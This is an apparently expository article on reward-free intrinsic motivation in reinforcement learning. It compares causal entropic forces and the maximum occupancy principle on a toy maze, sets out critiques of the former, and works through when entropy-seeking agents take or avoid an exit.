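# Intrinsic motivation without external reward: when entropy-based criteria solve goal-reaching tasks and when they fail

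## What it means to solve a maze without a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. A designer normally bases the reward on a task, such as scoring points in a video game or walking as far as possible. In research on intrinsic motivation, the agent instead maximises a quantity that isn't tied to a task, such as the variety of its possible futures, its control over what happens next, or the spread of places it visits. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to psychology, where Harlow observed in 1950 that monkeys will work at complex puzzles without outside inducement, and traces its use in reinforcement learning to work by Barto and colleagues in 2004.

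Agents with no external reward can look purposeful. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged "ant" that maximises the variety of its own actions and movements, and ends up walking, turning and jumping. When the same ant is rewarded for rightward speed instead, it settles into running to the right and does little else. Such narrow behaviour is a drawback in a model of animal behaviour, but it is what the designer wants in a maze with one exit, and it is not obvious that an agent built for variety can produce it.

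### Terms

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard formal setting. A state is everything about the present situation that affects the future. In a maze, the state is the cell the agent occupies. An action is a choice the agent can make in that state, such as a step north, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an agent at a junction might go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3.

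The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward with each step into the future. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives on the tenth move is worth $0.9^9$, or about 39 per cent, of the same reward on the first. Discounting gives the agent a horizon, as do methods that instead count a fixed number of steps $H$ and ignore everything after.

An absorbing state is one that the agent can never leave and in which only one action remains, like the final position of a chess game. Sutton and Barto use it as a formal way to represent the end of an episode (one run at the task). Their absorbing state leads only to itself and yields no further reward. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the physical example of a robot with a flat battery, which can only stay still.

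Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An even choice among four moves has an entropy of 2 bits, the 0.7/0.3 choice above has 0.88, and a forced move has none. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

If an agent presses one of four buttons at random and each button lights its own lamp, the lit lamp gives 2 bits of information about which button the agent pressed. If all four buttons light the same lamp, it gives no information about which one the agent pressed.

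### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is a score fixed by the task, independent of the agent's policy and of what the agent has learned. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The designer uses the reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their maze example, the agent receives −1 for every step before it escapes. One of their exercises describes a robot that receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and never gets better at escaping. The robot's total reward is +1 whether it wanders for a thousand steps or walks straight out, so the designer's reward does not favor a faster escape.

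An intrinsic reward is a score that depends on the agent's own policy, predictions, beliefs or experience and makes no reference to a task. Researchers define it slightly differently. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define it by its dependence on the policy. Their simplest intrinsic reward is $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which is larger when the agent takes an action that is less probable under its policy. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) instead defines an extrinsic reward as a static function that the agent's history does not alter. By this definition, a bonus for rarely visited cells is intrinsic because it shrinks as visits accumulate, even though its formula does not include the policy.

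Neither test quite works alone. Moreno-Bote and colleagues count as intrinsic a quantity called empowerment, which roughly measures how much an agent's actions can influence the states that follow. Its value in a given state doesn't depend on the agent's own policy, because it is a maximum over every possible way of acting there. It still counts as intrinsic because the agent calculates it from its own model of the environment, without reference to any task.

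A reward can arise inside the body and still be extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues give the example of hunger, which arises within an animal but drives it to seek something specific in the world, so they class it as internal but extrinsic. Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead treat food itself as a means to an intrinsic objective. Engineers often add intrinsic and extrinsic rewards together, as $r = \alpha\, r_{int} + \beta\, r_{ext}$, and the puzzle about mazes arises when $\beta$ is zero.

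### Three senses of success

In the weakest sense, an agent has "solved" a maze if it passed through the exit at some point. Even a random walk will eventually do this in a finite maze whose passages all run both ways. But Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that in some environments a random walk can take exponential time to reach the one part that matters.

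Solving the maze can also mean that the agent reliably goes to the exit and stops there, which is what most people would expect of a solution. Or it can mean that exploring without a goal prepares the agent to reach the exit quickly once someone names it as the goal.

In one experiment, mice explored a maze about as efficiently without a reward as with one. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave each of 20 mice free run of a branching maze for a night. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and for them one dead end dispensed water. The other ten had food and water at home and got nothing in the maze. To measure exploration, the researchers counted how many visits to dead ends a mouse needed before it had seen half of them, and divided 32 by that count. A perfect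 explorer scores 1.0 and a random walker 0.23. The thirsty mice averaged 0.385 and the others 0.384.

If the standard is passing through, the unrewarded mice did as well as the thirsty ones, but the thirsty mice also learned to reach the water reliably. All ten found it within 2,000 seconds, with no prior sign that there was any, and after about ten drinks they made few wrong turns on the way to it. Late in the night, roughly 75 per cent of their trips from the entrance to the water were perfect, which takes six correct choices among three options each. After a drink, they went back to exploring about 90 per cent of the time. The port's 90-second pause between drops gave them little reason to wait, so this is weak evidence about what a mouse would do at a true endpoint, but it does show that a mouse can learn to reach a place reliably without staying there.

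The mice also did something close to reaching a specified goal. On their first trip into the maze, most of them went all the way to a dead end, then walked straight back to the entrance without having been trained to return. They usually took a different route back from the one they had taken in.

Jin and colleagues formalized this kind of preparation. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without reward and records what happens. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be difficult, and must compute a policy using only its records. The policy's expected total reward must be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. For every state and time step, their algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns policies that get there. It then gathers data by running policies drawn at random from the resulting collection. The algorithm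 can ignore a state that even the best policy for getting there would almost never reach, since such a state can add little to any policy's expected total reward.

This generality is expensive. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that an agent which must be ready for any reward whatever needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\epsilon^2}$$

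episodes, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and the rules of the environment may differ from one time step to the next. When the agent knows the reward from the start, the matching figure has $|S|$ in place of $|S|^2$. For a maze of a hundred cells that is a hundredfold difference, constants and logarithms aside.

Preparing for any possible exit is easier than preparing for any possible reward function, though. If the exit could be any one of the cells, there are only $|S|$ rewards to prepare for. Ridel and Cohen show that the leading term drops back to $|S|$ when the agent knows beforehand that the reward will come from a list this short. For high accuracy, then, preparing for every possible exit takes about as much exploration as learning to reach a known one.

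Whether a reward-free criterion solves a maze therefore depends on whether success means passing through the exit, stopping there, or being able to reach it on request. An agent that roams widely may cross the exit on its way somewhere else without stopping. If it kept an accurate map as it went, it may also be very good at reaching the exit on request. A researcher who reports that the agent "solves mazes" and a critic who replies that it never settles anywhere could both be right about the same run.

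### The example maze

A very small maze is enough to show how the criteria differ. The agent starts at a junction with two one-way doors. One door leads to the centre of a 3 by 3 room, where the agent can always move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The other door leads to the start of a corridor, where the agent has only one available move at each step. It reaches the exit after $d$ moves along the corridor, or $d+1$ moves including the one through the door.

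The exit is an absorbing state in variant A and opens onto a large field in variant B. The agent enters the field far from its edge and always has nine moves available there: the eight compass directions and staying put.

| Place | Moves available | Entropy of an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 2 | 1 bit |
| Any cell of the room | 4 | 2 bits |
| Corridor | 1 | 0 |
| Exit, variant A | 1 | 0 |
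| Exit and field, variant B | 9 | 3.17 bits |

Every cell of the room offers four moves, but their effects depend on the cell. From the centre, they lead to four different cells. In a corner, two of them bump into walls, and an observer who sees the agent stay put cannot tell which wall it tried. If the agent is equally likely to choose each move, the next cell provides 2 bits of information about the move at the centre but only 1.5 bits in a corner. A criterion based on mutual information reflects this difference, while one that counts actions gives both cells the same value.

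Both variants are needed because treating an ending as a state where nothing more can happen is a modelling decision. Simulations usually represent death, for example, as an absorbing state with zero entropy. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that this is plausible only in toy settings, because a dying body physically disperses and entropy rises. Similarly, a program may halt when the agent leaves a maze, but an animal that leaves one has more room to move than before.

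Two simple agents serve as baselines. One is a random walker, which picks each door half the time and so reaches the exit on half its runs. If it starts each run at the junction, it has a 99.9 per cent chance ($1 - 2^{-10}$) of seeing the exit at least once in ten runs. Its chance of reaching the exit on the eleventh run is still one half. But if it had recorded a run that reached the exit, it could now go straight there when asked, because in a maze this small one visit shows everything about the corridor.

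The other baseline receives an extrinsic reward of +1 for moving from the corridor into the exit, and no other reward. The exit door has value $\gamma^d$ and the room door has value 0, so for any discount factor above zero the agent takes the exit door, however long the corridor is. This holds only because the room gives no reward. Under a criterion that scores variety or control, the room may give a reward at every step, and the agent's choice can then depend on the length of the corridor.

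Even this agent does not necessarily stop. In variant A it stops because it cannot leave the absorbing state. In variant B, once it has collected its single point, all nine moves have the same value, so it has no reason to stay. A designer who wants it to stay at the exit has to reward it for each step it spends there.

### The question in general form

Kiefer describes intrinsic motivation as choosing actions by structural features of the agent and its interaction with the environment, instead of by a purpose-built reward function. In a maze, a reward-free criterion is a fixed function of the environment's structure: how many moves are available at each place, where they lead, and how predictable they are. Criteria that involve learning also use the agent's experience so far. The designer's label "exit" is never an input, so the agent prefers the exit only if the exit happens to score well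 on that function.

Without a label marking the endpoint, a criterion does no better than a random walk when averaged over the two possible endpoints. Let $q$ be the probability that a given criterion sends the agent through the corridor door on a single run. If the endpoint is at the end of the corridor, the agent reaches it with probability $q$. If the designer had instead made the centre of the room the endpoint and changed nothing else, the agent would behave exactly the same and succeed with probability $1-q$. The average over the two placements is one half for every $q$, which is the random walker's score. This argument doesn't apply to reaching the exit on request, because the agent does receive the label in that task, though late.

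However, designers do not place endpoints at random. Exits tend to share features, such as open ground beyond them or the end of the episode, and a criterion that rewards one of these features can do much better than one half. A criterion can also do much worse. Variants A and B have the same junction, room and corridor, and the designer wants the agent to take the same door in both. They differ only in what lies at the corridor's far end, so if a criterion sends the agent through different doors, that difference must be the cause.

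## Causal entropic forces

A criterion can respond to distant states only if it accounts for more than the next step. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which it could follow the widest variety of paths over a given future period. The formula for this force includes no task or reward, yet in simulations the force balanced a pole and led discs to solve two puzzles based on tests of animal intelligence.

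### From entropy to a force

Some ordinary forces come from entropy. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules can arrange themselves in more ways when the band is slack. Physicists write such a force as temperature times the gradient of entropy, which points in the direction entropy rises fastest.

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this form but applied it to the paths a system could follow from its present state, instead of to its present arrangements. They define the causal path entropy as

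$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

Here $X$ stands for the present state $x(0)$, and the integral runs over every path $x(t)$ of duration $\tau$ that starts there. Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ only supplies physical units. Apart from that, this is the usual entropy formula with whole paths as the outcomes. The force at the present state $X_0$ is

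$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}.$$

The formula has two free parameters: the "causal path temperature" $T_c$, which sets the strength of the force, and the horizon $\tau$. The force vanishes as the horizon shrinks to zero, because there is no future to compare. It also vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere, since no position offers more paths than another, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, since each starting state leads to exactly one path. In the simulations, a heat bath supplied the randomness by jolting the forced objects at short intervals.

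An agent could estimate the force by Monte Carlo sampling, using a model of its world to simulate many random futures, each beginning with a random push. It would then average these first pushes, giving more weight to those that allow a greater diversity of later paths. This diversity covers the motion of everything in the system, including objects the force doesn't act on directly.

### The four simulations

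Wissner-Gross and Freer first applied the force to a particle in a two-dimensional box, and the particle moved to the centre. They argue that random motion has the most paths open from the centre because it is the farthest point from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion the particle's average position would also drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

The second system was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, which swung the pole up and then kept it upright. From the upright position, the cart can swing the pole to any other angle with little energy, so many different futures are reachable. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but it would favour one direction of rotation, which Wissner-Gross and Freer argue would limit the variety of its angular momentum.

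The tool-use puzzle resembles tests that researchers have given to chimpanzees and crows. A small disc sits inside a tube, and the force acts on a large disc that cannot fit inside. A second small disc lies outside the tube. The large disc knocked the second disc into the tube, where it drove out the first. The large disc could then push the released disc directly.

In the cooperation puzzle, based on experiments with chimpanzees, rooks and elephants, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle within reach. A string connected the handles and ran around a bar that carried a third disc, which neither could reach. Pulling on both ends at once moved the bar much more strongly than pulling on one end. The two discs started in asymmetric positions, so they had to coordinate when they began to push. The force acted on each disc independently, yet they lined up, pushed down together and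 brought the third disc within reach.

In both puzzles the discs reach the apparent goal because a disc that can move freely, or that others can hit, adds possible paths to the system. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) explained that in the first puzzle, the three discs have more ways to arrange themselves once one of them is out of the tube. The formula does not identify that disc as food or as a prize. A commenter on the forum thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* objected that one can run such a simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then label them a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The objection is fair, because if the designer had wanted the disc to stay in the tube, the same run would have been a failure.

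Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the energies already present in the system, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and when the horizon was longer than the system's natural time scale. For the pole, this time scale is the time it takes to swing through half a circle under gravity.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argues that the force as defined should be zero in simulations of this kind. The argument applies to any system in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. For such a system, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps:

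$$S(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[s(x_t)\mid x_0\right],$$

where $s(x)$ is the entropy of the next step from state $x$. With Gaussian noise, $s(x)$ depends only on how large the random jolts are. Gravity or a spring can shift the centre of the distribution of next states, but neither makes that distribution wider or narrower. If the jolts are the same size everywhere, every state therefore has the same path entropy. There is no gradient to follow and no force. This holds for time steps of any length, however short.

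Walls that absorb whatever hits them can change the result, because they remove some paths and the entropy can then depend on how close the system is to a wall. But Kappen points out that the walls in the 2013 simulations were elastic. A path that bounces off an elastic wall is a mirror image of the path that would have carried on through it, so the bounce leaves the entropy unchanged. Kappen allows that the argument could fail if the entropy covered only some of the moving parts, which might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles but not the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer mention no such restriction and measure path diversity over all the parts.

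In continuous time the path entropy diverges, so Kappen considers relative entropy, which measures how far the system's paths depart from those of a reference dynamics. This quantity can depend on the starting state and so could produce a force. But it requires a choice of reference, and the 2013 paper doesn't specify one. In a maze this choice would matter a great deal, because a reference that drifts towards the exit would contain information about where the exit is.

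The simulated particle may have moved because practical calculations replace path entropy with something easier to estimate. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, estimate path entropy from how widely each sampled trajectory spreads around its own average position. The programmer dyth (2017), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, attempted to reimplement the particle-in-a-box experiment. According to a GitHub description of the method, the algorithm estimates how likely the system is to reach each random walk's destination and uses this to weight the first steps. Both quantities vary with position even when the walls are elastic, because walks that start beside a wall end up bunched into a smaller area. An agent that maximises either one would head for the middle of a box, but it would be maximising the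 spread of places within reach rather than the path entropy in the formula.

Canessa (2013) argued in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that the main relations in the 2013 equations had already appeared in Canessa's own 2004 model, in which non-interacting particles form an elastic body. This is a separate complaint about priority and has no bearing on whether the force exists or what it does.

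### What the force would do in the example maze

None of the four systems was a maze with an exit, so what follows is inference. The natural way to apply the method to a maze is to compare the path entropy behind the two doors, with the random walker's choices as the source of randomness. Kappen's sum makes this easy to calculate. His objection doesn't apply here, because the number of available moves, and therefore the randomness, varies from place to place.

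Suppose that a path is a sequence of cells. In the room, the next step then has an entropy of 1.5 bits from a corner and 2 bits from any other cell. A random walker spends equal time in all nine cells in the long run, which gives an average of about 1.78 bits per step. The corridor and variant A's exit add nothing, while each step in variant B's field adds 3.17 bits. For a corridor of five moves, the totals are:

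| Moves counted after the door | Room | Exit door, variant A | Exit door, variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 20.0 bits | 0 | 19.0 bits |
| 12 | 21.8 bits | 0 | 22.2 bits |
| 20 | 36.0 bits | 0 | 47.5 bits |

In variant A the force favours the room at every horizon that extends past the door, and more strongly as the horizon gets longer. In variant B it favours the exit if the horizon is longer than about 2.3 times the length of the corridor, and the room if it is shorter. $T_c$ determines how reliably the agent takes the favoured door. Later work replaces the horizon's sharp cutoff with a discount factor.

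Even in variant B, the agent would not stop at the exit. Far from the edge of the field, every position offers the same moves, so the force vanishes and the agent wanders at random. It succeeds only in the weakest of the three senses, by passing through the exit.

This result also depends on the maze being a grid. If a physical particle moved through passages of the same shape, with elastic walls and equally strong jolts everywhere, Kappen's argument would apply again, so the exact force at the junction would be zero whatever lay beyond either door.

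### The claim of a general model

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that causal entropic forces might provide a general, potentially universal, model of adaptive behaviour. Their argument starts from the two puzzles, in which a simple physical process produced something like tool use and cooperation. After Kappen's comment, it is unclear whether that process was the one they defined. Even if it was, two small puzzles are limited evidence for a universal model, especially since the solution to both happened to be freeing an object.

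They then connect these behaviours to the theory of the human "cognitive niche", which holds that humans evolved an unusual combination of mental abilities to adapt faster than natural selection allows. Tool use and cooperation are central to that theory, so the puzzles are a reasonable test. But the animal experiments behind them were designed to find out whether an animal can work out how to get something it wants, and a disc under this force has no particular goal.

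A real agent could plausibly compute the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world, but much of the difficulty then lies in the model. In variant B, the agent turns towards the exit only if its model already includes the field at the end of the corridor. The agent has to acquire that model some other way, because the force only determines how to use it.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents with many futures open to them would cope better with change, and so might have a survival advantage. Their simulations don't test this because they include no reproduction or selection.

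The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in a *New Yorker* article, which Davis lists in *Writings for a general audience* as "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything", 6 May 2013. Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that one of their objections was that the physics is made up, because real particles don't obviously behave as though they were maximising their future paths. Ball had noted in April that Wissner-Gross and Freer simply imposed the force on their particles.

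Ball at first objected to the criticism, but he partly changed his mind on 16 May after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. The video claimed that the company's software could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so", and Ball wondered whether it had made any money or had just done reasonably well in a simple simulated market. He concluded that Marcus and Davis were mainly attacking claims like these, and that their scepticism was understandable. He still found the paper interesting and soberly presented. Physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule, and he thought this was a good way to build intuition.

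Davis attributed part of the disagreement to a difference between disciplines. Physicists may admire a short equation that produces a rough approximation of intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and, in his words, "care very little about parsimony". To meet that second standard, the force has to solve problems that are hard for existing methods, and the demonstrations with a box, a pole and two puzzles don't show that it can.

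### Groups of agents

Researchers have since applied the idea to animal groups and swarms. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) begins with a choice much like the one at the junction. One door leads to four further options and the other to only one, but the agents don't know which is which. The model assigns agents at random to the final options in each of the two possible arrangements, then averages the results. The group tends to stay together. For eight agents, the formula gives a 17 per cent chance that all take the same door, compared with 0.8 per cent if each tossed a coin.

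If the agents did know, the same rule would send each of them through the door with four options 80 per cent of the time. Mann and Garnett also consider branches that die out, and the model sends no agents down such a branch while another survives. If leaving the maze ends the run, the exit in variant A is a branch that dies out.

In larger simulations, the agents' behavior depends heavily on what the entropy is computed over. Hornischer and colleagues simulated 800 discs that treat each other as obstacles to their future movement. When the sampled trajectories were shorter than a disc's diameter, the discs stayed scattered at random. As the trajectories grew to about eleven diameters, the discs formed short chains, then a labyrinth, then a pattern of cells.

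Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, instead had each agent maximise the variety of what it might see, and the agents moved together in groups. Devereux and Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, developed this into a model based on path entropy. At each step, an agent picks one of five moves by comparing the views it could have over the next few steps, with other agents appearing as dark patches on a ring of sensors. Depending on their speed and turning ability, the agents form aligned flocks like those of birds, or looser rotating clusters like those of fish or insects. The space has no walls, so a lone agent would see the same blank view wherever it went, but the presence of other agents makes some positions better than others.

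Other agents therefore obstruct an agent that maximises the entropy of its movements, but an agent that maximises the entropy of its views gains by staying close to them. Switching from movements to views could also reverse the result in variant B. The field offers nine moves at every step, but if it is featureless, an agent that maximises the variety of its views may do better in the room, where the walls look different from each cell. By deciding what counts as a different path, the designer can affect whether the agent goes to the exit without ever mentioning the exit.

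Patterns in a group are weak evidence that its members are maximising anything. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, simulated agents that wander at random on a grid, with no foresight, and stop when they touch at least two others. They form long chains, which connect one side of the grid to the other once agents fill about 46 per cent of the cells, compared with about 59 per cent for agents that are placed at random and don't move.

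None of these rules gives a group a particular destination. Turley and Turner (2026), in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, added one by giving some agents a preferred direction. Each agent $i$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\omega_i\,\mathbf{v}_i(a)\cdot\mathbf{M}_i + S_i(a),$$

where $S_i(a)$ is the entropy of its possible future views after that action, $\mathbf{v}_i(a)$ is its resulting velocity, and $\mathbf{M}_i$ is the preferred direction. The weight $\omega_i$ is zero for agents without a preference.

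In groups of 50, the flock stayed together when the preference was weak or the change of direction was small. When the preference was stronger, the agents that had it drew some of the others away with them, and when it was very strong, they left whether or not others followed. The entropy term held the flock together, but the direction came entirely from $\mathbf{M}_i$, which Turley and Turner set by hand. They note that $\mathbf{M}_i$ could equally well point towards a target location, such as a maze exit.

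## Maximising path entropy: when the exit attracts the agent and when it repels it

A causal entropic force is calculated by comparing futures up to a fixed cutoff, and its strength is a free parameter. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) turn a similar idea into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It uses a discount factor instead of a cutoff, and the policy follows from the objective. They call this the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), because the agent tries to occupy as much of the space of future paths as it can. In the example maze, MOP gives an exact probability for each door, which depends heavily on the corridor's length and what lies beyond it.

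### The objective

At each step the agent receives the intrinsic reward

$$-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\beta\ln p(s'\mid s,a),$$

where the action weight $\alpha$ is positive and the state weight $\beta$ is zero or more. The first term is the simple intrinsic reward described earlier, which favours rare actions. The second is large when the action has an improbable result. On average the two terms become entropies, so the value of a state under policy $\pi$ is

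$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right].$$

$H(A\mid s)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state $s$, and $H(S'\mid s,a)$ is the entropy of the next state after it takes action $a$ there. Both are in nats (natural logarithms), so one bit is about 0.69 nats.

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose one door opens at random onto either of two rooms, a second door always opens onto a third, and all three rooms are equally good. An agent with $\alpha=\beta=1$ takes the first door twice as often as the second, while an agent with $\beta=0$ takes them equally often. A positive $\beta$ can also attract the agent to places where events are merely noisy. In a deterministic environment such as the example maze, the second entropy is always zero, so $\beta$ has no effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set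 $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ unless they state otherwise.

The formula does not depend on where the agent has been. A cell the agent has crossed a thousand times has the same value as one it has never entered, if the same future paths are available from both. An exit therefore gains no value from being unexplored.

### Why entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set a few conditions on any measure of how much path space an agent occupies, and prove that only entropy meets them. They suppose that a transition with probability $p$ brings a gain $C(p)$. Rarer transitions must bring a larger gain, and $C$ must have a continuous derivative. The expected gain from two steps taken as a single event must also equal the sum of the expected gains from the first and second steps.

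The proof is short. A step that is certain to happen must bring no gain, because two such steps in a row are also certain, which gives $C(1)=C(1)+C(1)$. Next, take a step of probability $t$ followed by an even choice among $n$ options. Additivity requires

$$C(t/n)=C(t)+C(1/n).$$

Differentiating with respect to $t$ and multiplying by $t$ shows that $tC'(t)$ has the same value at $t$ and at $t/n$. Because $C$ is smooth, this holds for every value between 0 and 1, so $tC'(t)$ is a constant, $-k$. Integrating gives $C(t)=-k\ln t$, whose average over all transitions is entropy. The same argument covers discounting if $\gamma$ is the probability that a path continues for another step.

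The theorem covers only the case where an action and its result have equal weight, because $p$ in the proof is their joint probability. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues generalise the objective to unequal weights afterwards, including the $\beta=0$ used in most of the simulations. The weighting makes no difference in a deterministic maze.

The theorem also does not show why an agent should maximise occupancy. The case for that rests on other observations, for example that infants babble and move without evident reward, and that designers' reward functions are often arbitrary.

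### From the objective to a policy

The best policy balances two things: the entropy of the present choice and the value of the places it leads to. Let $Q(s,a)$ stand for everything that action $a$ brings apart from its own rarity:

$$Q(s,a)=\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

The optimal value $V^*$ then satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it:

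$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

The probabilities must add up to one, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a\mid s)$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)-\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\alpha+\mu=0.$$

Only the first two terms depend on the action, so $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ must equal $Q(s,a)/\alpha$ plus a constant. Normalising gives the policy, a form known as a softmax:

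$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

It follows that $-\alpha\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)=\alpha\ln Z(s)-Q(s,a)$. Inserting this into the Bellman equation cancels $Q$ and leaves the optimal value as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

$$V^*(s)=\alpha\ln\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

If a state offers $n$ actions that each have value $Q$, the state's value is $Q+\alpha\ln n$. Even a poor extra action raises the state's value, so the agent never rules out an available action completely.

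The equation has $V^*$ on both sides, since $Q$ depends on the value of the next state. A computer can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the formula repeatedly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges, that the solution is unique, and that no other policy does better from any state.

With $\beta=0$, the action weight $\alpha$ drops out of the policy, because doubling it doubles every value and leaves the ratio $Q/\alpha$ unchanged. The discount factor is the only remaining parameter, and the designer has no counterpart to the causal path temperature, which set how reliably an agent followed the force.

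### The two doors

Take $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$ in the example maze. Every cell of the room offers four moves, and all of them lead to cells of equal value, so

$$V_{\text{room}}=\ln 4+0.9\,V_{\text{room}}=\frac{\ln 4}{0.1}=13.86.$$

Repeated application of the formula, starting from zero, gives 1.39, then 2.63, then 3.76, and climbs towards this figure. A corridor cell has a single move and so no entropy of its own. Its value is 0.9 times that of the next cell, and the start of the corridor is worth $\gamma^d V_{\text{exit}}$. The policy formula then gives the probability of the exit door:

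$$P(\text{exit door})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[\gamma\,(V_{\text{room}}-\gamma^{d}V_{\text{exit}})\big]}.$$

In variant A the exit is an absorbing state, so its value is 0. The probability is $1/(1+4^9)$, or about 4 in a million, regardless of the corridor's length. This exit is mathematically equivalent to death in the simulations of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. The agent avoids it for the same reason that their agents avoid starvation and predators, and this keeps it from finishing the maze.

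In variant B, the field has a value of $\ln 9/0.1=21.97$. The walk along the corridor reduces this value, and the agent gives up the room's value of 13.86 to make the walk.

| Corridor length $d$ | Field's value at the start of the corridor | Probability of the exit door |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.02 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14.42 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 12.97 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 11.68 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 0.004 |

The preference flips near $d=4.4$. In general, the exit attracts the agent only if what lies behind it, discounted by the walk, offers more than staying:

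$$\gamma^{d}\,V_{\text{exit}}>V_{\text{room}}.$$

Both values contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels, so the condition in variant B is $\gamma^d>\ln 4/\ln 9=0.63$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the preference flips near $d=46$, so the agent almost always enters a corridor of ten moves, compared with 0.4 per cent of the time at $\gamma=0.9$. Unlike the extrinsically rewarded agent described earlier, this one receives intrinsic reward at every step in the room, so a designer who chooses $\gamma$ without considering the maze may inadvertently determine whether the agent leaves it.

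A larger field compensates poorly for a short horizon, because its value grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves available at each step. At $\gamma=0.9$, the field would need about 90,000 available moves at every step to draw the agent down a corridor 20 moves long.

When the agent does take the corridor, it accepts several steps with no choice in return for more choice later. Kiefer suggests that MOP agents can seem to pursue goals because the aim of occupying more paths in the long run restrains their tendency to maximise entropy at each step. In variant B, an agent with $\gamma$ close to zero would be indifferent between the doors, since it would hardly count anything beyond its present choice.

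The figure for the room depends on counting a push against a wall as a move, which the example maze allows. In the grid worlds that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated, agents near a wall have fewer moves available. Under that rule, a corner of the room offers two moves and the middle of a wall three, so the value of arriving at the centre falls from 13.86 to 10.75, and the flip moves from $d=4.4$ to $d=6.8$. With the same walls and rewards, the agent at $d=6$ takes the exit door with probability 0.70 instead of 0.12.

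Once in the field, the agent wanders at random, just as it would under a causal entropic force.

### Very long horizons: the maximal entropy random walk

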